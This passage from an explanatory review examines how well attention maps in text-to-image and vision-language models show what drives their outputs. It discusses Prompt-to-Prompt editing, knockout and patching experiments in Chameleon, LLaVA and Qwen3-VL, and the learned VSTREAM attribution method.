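- To add a phrase, such as "children drawing of" before "a castle next to a river", it copies only the maps of words that both prompts contain.
- To strengthen or weaken a word, such as "fluffy" in "a fluffy red ball", it multiplies that word's map by a number between −2 and 2 and leaves the other weights as they are, so the weights no longer sum to 1.

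Hertz and colleagues changed a prompt from a lemon cake to other kinds of cake. The cake kept its shape and position when they copied the attention maps from the original image, but its structure changed completely when they didn't. They also copied only the map for "butterfly" and got much the same butterfly on a series of different objects.

The evidence consists mainly of example pictures, but they leave little doubt that the maps affect the output. In one especially informative failure, Hertz and colleagues replaced "bicycle" with "car" and copied the maps at every step, and the model still drew a bicycle. The values came from the new prompt, which did not mention a bicycle, so the pattern of weights must have carried the bicycle's shape. Copying the maps for fewer steps let the model draw a car, which fits their observation that the early steps determine the composition.

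*Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) finds a looser connection between attention maps and effects. It adds a concept to the prompt partway through generation and records whether the concept appears in the finished picture. The concept's attention map tends to be clearer and more concentrated at the steps where adding it succeeds more often. However, the maps are compared by eye, and a map could become clearer simply because the image now contains the object.

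### Why a working map can still credit the wrong word

Prompt-to-Prompt works as long as changing the map changes the picture in a useful way. For attribution, a word's weight at a location would also have to reflect how much that word contributes there. In the bicycle example, the map labelled "car" determined the shape of a bicycle, so the word "car" did not supply the shape.

A map can also take its shape from another word. Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu (2024), in *Text Embedding is Not All You Need*, found that words with similar text vectors tend to have similar attention maps. They derive an approximate formula under some assumptions about the queries:

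similarity of two maps ≈ exp(−d²/2)

Here d is the distance between the two words' vectors, with each direction weighted by how much the picture's queries vary along it. The maps are identical when d is 0, and their similarity falls to 0.61 when d is 1 and to 0.01 when d is 3. The formula uses the words' vectors and the spread of the queries, but not what each word adds to the picture.

Suppose a prompt mentions a car and a clock, and both words receive a weight of 0.4 at a location where the model is drawing a car. If the value for "car" is 10 and the value for "clock" is 0.5, the words contribute 4 and 0.2. DAAM would still highlight the location equally for both words. A person looking at the map for "clock" would conclude that the word had helped draw the car.

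Such overlaps often coincide with mistakes. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from prompts that named two objects. When the objects belonged to the same category, like a giraffe and a zebra, the outlines from their maps overlapped by 46.7% on average, compared with 22.9% for other pairs. The model drew both objects correctly in 52% of the same-category pictures and 61% of the others. Kim and colleagues found that pictures with a missing object tended to have more similar maps for the two nouns.

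At least some of the overlap between the maps comes from the words, because Kim and colleagues found the link between word vectors and maps as early as the first step, when the picture is still almost pure noise. A missing object could also make the maps overlap, because two nouns then have to share the only object in the picture.

If a prompt asks for a black car and a white clock, each colour word should have a map much like that of the object it describes. Kim and colleagues found that the text vectors of such pairs are no closer than those of unrelated words in the prompt. The text encoder's attention distinguishes the pairs, but little of this information reaches the encoder's output. The researchers suspect this is because most of the encoder's attention goes to the marker that opens the prompt, an attention sink. The similarity between two maps is therefore partly a by-product of the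 text encoder, and doesn't reliably show which adjective the model has applied to which noun.

A method called OVAM can draw a map for a word that was never in the prompt. According to *BiasMap* (2025), it calculates new keys for the chosen word and compares them with the queries from the original run. If the chosen text is the prompt itself, the maps are the same as those from the original run. When the word wasn't in the prompt, the map can only show where the picture's queries resemble that word. *BiasMap* describes the map as showing the word's influence, but a word that the model never received can't have influenced the picture.

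Some methods don't use attention weights. *DreamReader* (2026) mentions one that locates a word's information in the picture using only the denoising network's outputs. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 put text and image positions into one sequence and process them with self-attention. *ELBO-T2IAlign* (2025) extracts a text–image section from the larger attention matrix and treats it as a cross-attention map. In these generators, the total share of attention given to words can vary between image positions.

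### Self-attention models: the end-of-image token in Chameleon

The remaining experiments use models that answer questions or write captions and have no cross-attention layers. One of them is Chameleon, which its developers trained from scratch to handle images and text as a single sequence. The image tokens come first, followed by an end-of-image token and then the text tokens. The end-of-image token can attend to the whole image, and the text tokens can then get the image's content from that token.

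Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, measured how the words in Chameleon-7B divide their attention between these positions. In the middle and late layers, between 66% and 86% of the attention to the picture went to its last token. The end-of-image token received 40% to 50% between layers 2 and 6, and at least 15% to 20% in the second half of the model. They then blocked the words' attention to different positions, with these results on question answering (VQAv2) and two captioning datasets:

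| Blocked for the words | VQAv2 | MS-COCO captions | Flickr30k captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Last image token | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| All image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| End-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Blocking the end-of-image token does far more damage than blocking the last image token, which receives most of the attention, and more than blocking all the image tokens together. An attention map from a middle or late layer would therefore have pointed to the wrong token, while one from layers 2 to 6 would have made the end-of-image token more prominent.

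Serra and colleagues say that no special token except the end-of-image token plays a significant role. That fits the 34-billion-parameter version, where blocking the last image token lowers the VQAv2 score only from 0.59 to 0.58. But in the 7-billion version, blocking the last image token lowers the MS-COCO score by a third, which is most of the loss from blocking all the image tokens. The token's contribution is less clear. Its vectors contain almost no information about which animal a picture shows, so some of the damage could come from disturbing an attention sink that the later layers depend on.

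Knockouts can cause damage beyond the loss of information. Blocking all the image tokens in a version of LLaVA, another image–text model, reduced its VQAv2 score from 0.80 to 0.00. Yet the models that Palacios and colleagues tested, including other versions of LLaVA, answer about 40% of VQAv2 questions correctly with no picture in the prompt. A model that had only lost the picture should therefore still answer some questions correctly. The score of zero suggests that the knockout left the model unable to give an acceptable answer.

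Activation patching strengthens the case for Chameleon's end-of-image token. Serra and colleagues copied the token's vector from a picture of one animal, such as an alligator, into a run on a picture of another, such as a camel. At the best layers, the first animal became the more probable answer in about 90% of cases. The same patch had no measurable effect in LLaVA, where the picture's content reaches the words through many image tokens.

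### When the model has a second route

Salazar and colleagues give the clearest example of a knockout that misses the route a model normally uses. They tested Qwen3-VL-4B, also a self-attention model, on recognising objects, describing their relative positions, and locating them in the image. The final prompt position, where the model produces its answer, can attend directly to the image tokens. It can also attend to the question tokens, which may already contain information from the image.

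To find out whether the model relies on the image tokens or the question's words, they replaced the words' vectors in every layer with those from a run on another picture, so that the image tokens supported one answer and the words another. For object recognition, the answer followed the image in 100% of cases with simple drawn shapes and 97% with photographs. For spatial relations, it followed the words in 98% of cases with drawn shapes and 91% with photographs.

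They then blocked each route in turn. The table gives the change in accuracy on photographs, in percentage points.

| Task | Answer usually follows | Image to final position blocked | Image to question's words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Image tokens | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relations | Question's words | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Locating an object | Question's words | +3.6 | −18.3 |

Blocking the direct route has almost no effect on recognition, even though patching had identified it as the main route for that task. The model can still use the vectors for the question's words, which already contain the answer. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with noise and restored only these vectors from the original run, the model still recognised 82% of the objects in photographs and all of the drawn shapes.

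The patching result shows only that the image tokens prevail when they contradict the words. The words may still contribute when the two agree, as they do in a normal run. The knockouts also left the prompt's special tokens unblocked. Salazar and colleagues suggest this is one reason why blocking the link from the words to the final position did little harm. The unblocked tokens could also help explain the result for the direct route, given what Serra and colleagues found in Chameleon.

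The route also varies with the input. When the model located objects, its answer followed the image for simple shapes but mostly followed the words for photographs. Listing the possible answers in the prompt made object recognition rely more on the words for the same pictures. A heatmap of the final position's attention to the picture would miss the content that arrives through the words. In these tasks the model can answer well without attention from that position to the picture, although other researchers have treated low attention there as a fault to correct.

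Palacios and colleagues found another process that attention from words to pictures doesn't show. In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, blocking the words' attention to the picture in layers 6 to 12 made little difference to performance, but performance fell sharply when they also stopped updating the image tokens in those layers. The model was apparently still processing the picture there before passing the result to the words in later layers.

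### Predicting the effect of a knockout from attention

So far, attention has been a poor guide to which links matter in self-attention models. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, show that the full set of weights contains much more information than the usual average. They studied four models that write out long reasoning about a picture before answering, and wanted to show which part of the picture supports each step while the model is still writing.

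Their method, VSTREAM, divides a picture into regions such as objects and blocks of text. During training, it blocks random combinations of regions in every layer and head and measures how much less likely the model's original text becomes. It also records how much attention each head gave to each region in the normal run. A linear formula then learns to predict the first from the second:

predicted effect of a region = Σ wₕ × (average attention from head h to the region)

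The sum covers every head in every layer. Each wₕ is a learned number that is the same for every picture and can be negative. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 combinations each and took about four and a half hours on one GPU. After training, the method needs only the attention weights that the model already computes.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The first column is the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects. The second is how much blocking the five highest-ranked regions lowers the log-probability of the text.

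| Method | Rank correlation | Fall after blocking top five | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Attention, averaged over heads and layers | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| VSTREAM | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Results for the other three models were similar, with correlations of 0.70 for VSTREAM and 0.40 or 0.41 for averaged attention. The predicted effects accounted for 65% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.65). If the logarithms are natural, blocking VSTREAM's top five regions reduces the text's probability to 37% of its original value, compared with 75% for the top five chosen by averaged attention.

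The correlation of 0.31 for random scores is odd, since a random ranking should average about zero. This may be because Kang and colleagues calculated it over combinations of regions, where blocking more regions generally does more harm however they are ranked. Correlations therefore seem meaningful only above about 0.3. Relative to random scores, averaged attention achieves only about a fifth of VSTREAM's improvement in each of the first two columns.

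VSTREAM uses the same attention weights as the average, so the large gap must come from how it combines them. Attention in some heads predicts an effect much better than attention in others, and these differences are stable enough that one set of learned numbers works on new pictures. The differences are less stable across tasks. When Kang and colleagues trained the formula on mathematics problems, its correlation was 0.72 on other mathematics problems but 0.54 on documents. Training on a mixture of tasks removed most of this drop.

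This is the most favourable result for attention in self-attention models, but it doesn't validate an ordinary heatmap. The formula works because it learned how much each head matters from thousands of knockouts, which a developer would need to repeat for a new model. It also predicts the effect of blocking a region, so a region whose content is available elsewhere in the picture may still get a low score. Kang and colleagues trained it only on examples that the model had answered correctly. On incorrect chains of reasoning, its accuracy began to fall about a fifth of the way through. They propose using that fall as an early warning of a wrong answer, but it also makes the attributions least reliable when a developer is looking for the source of a mistake.
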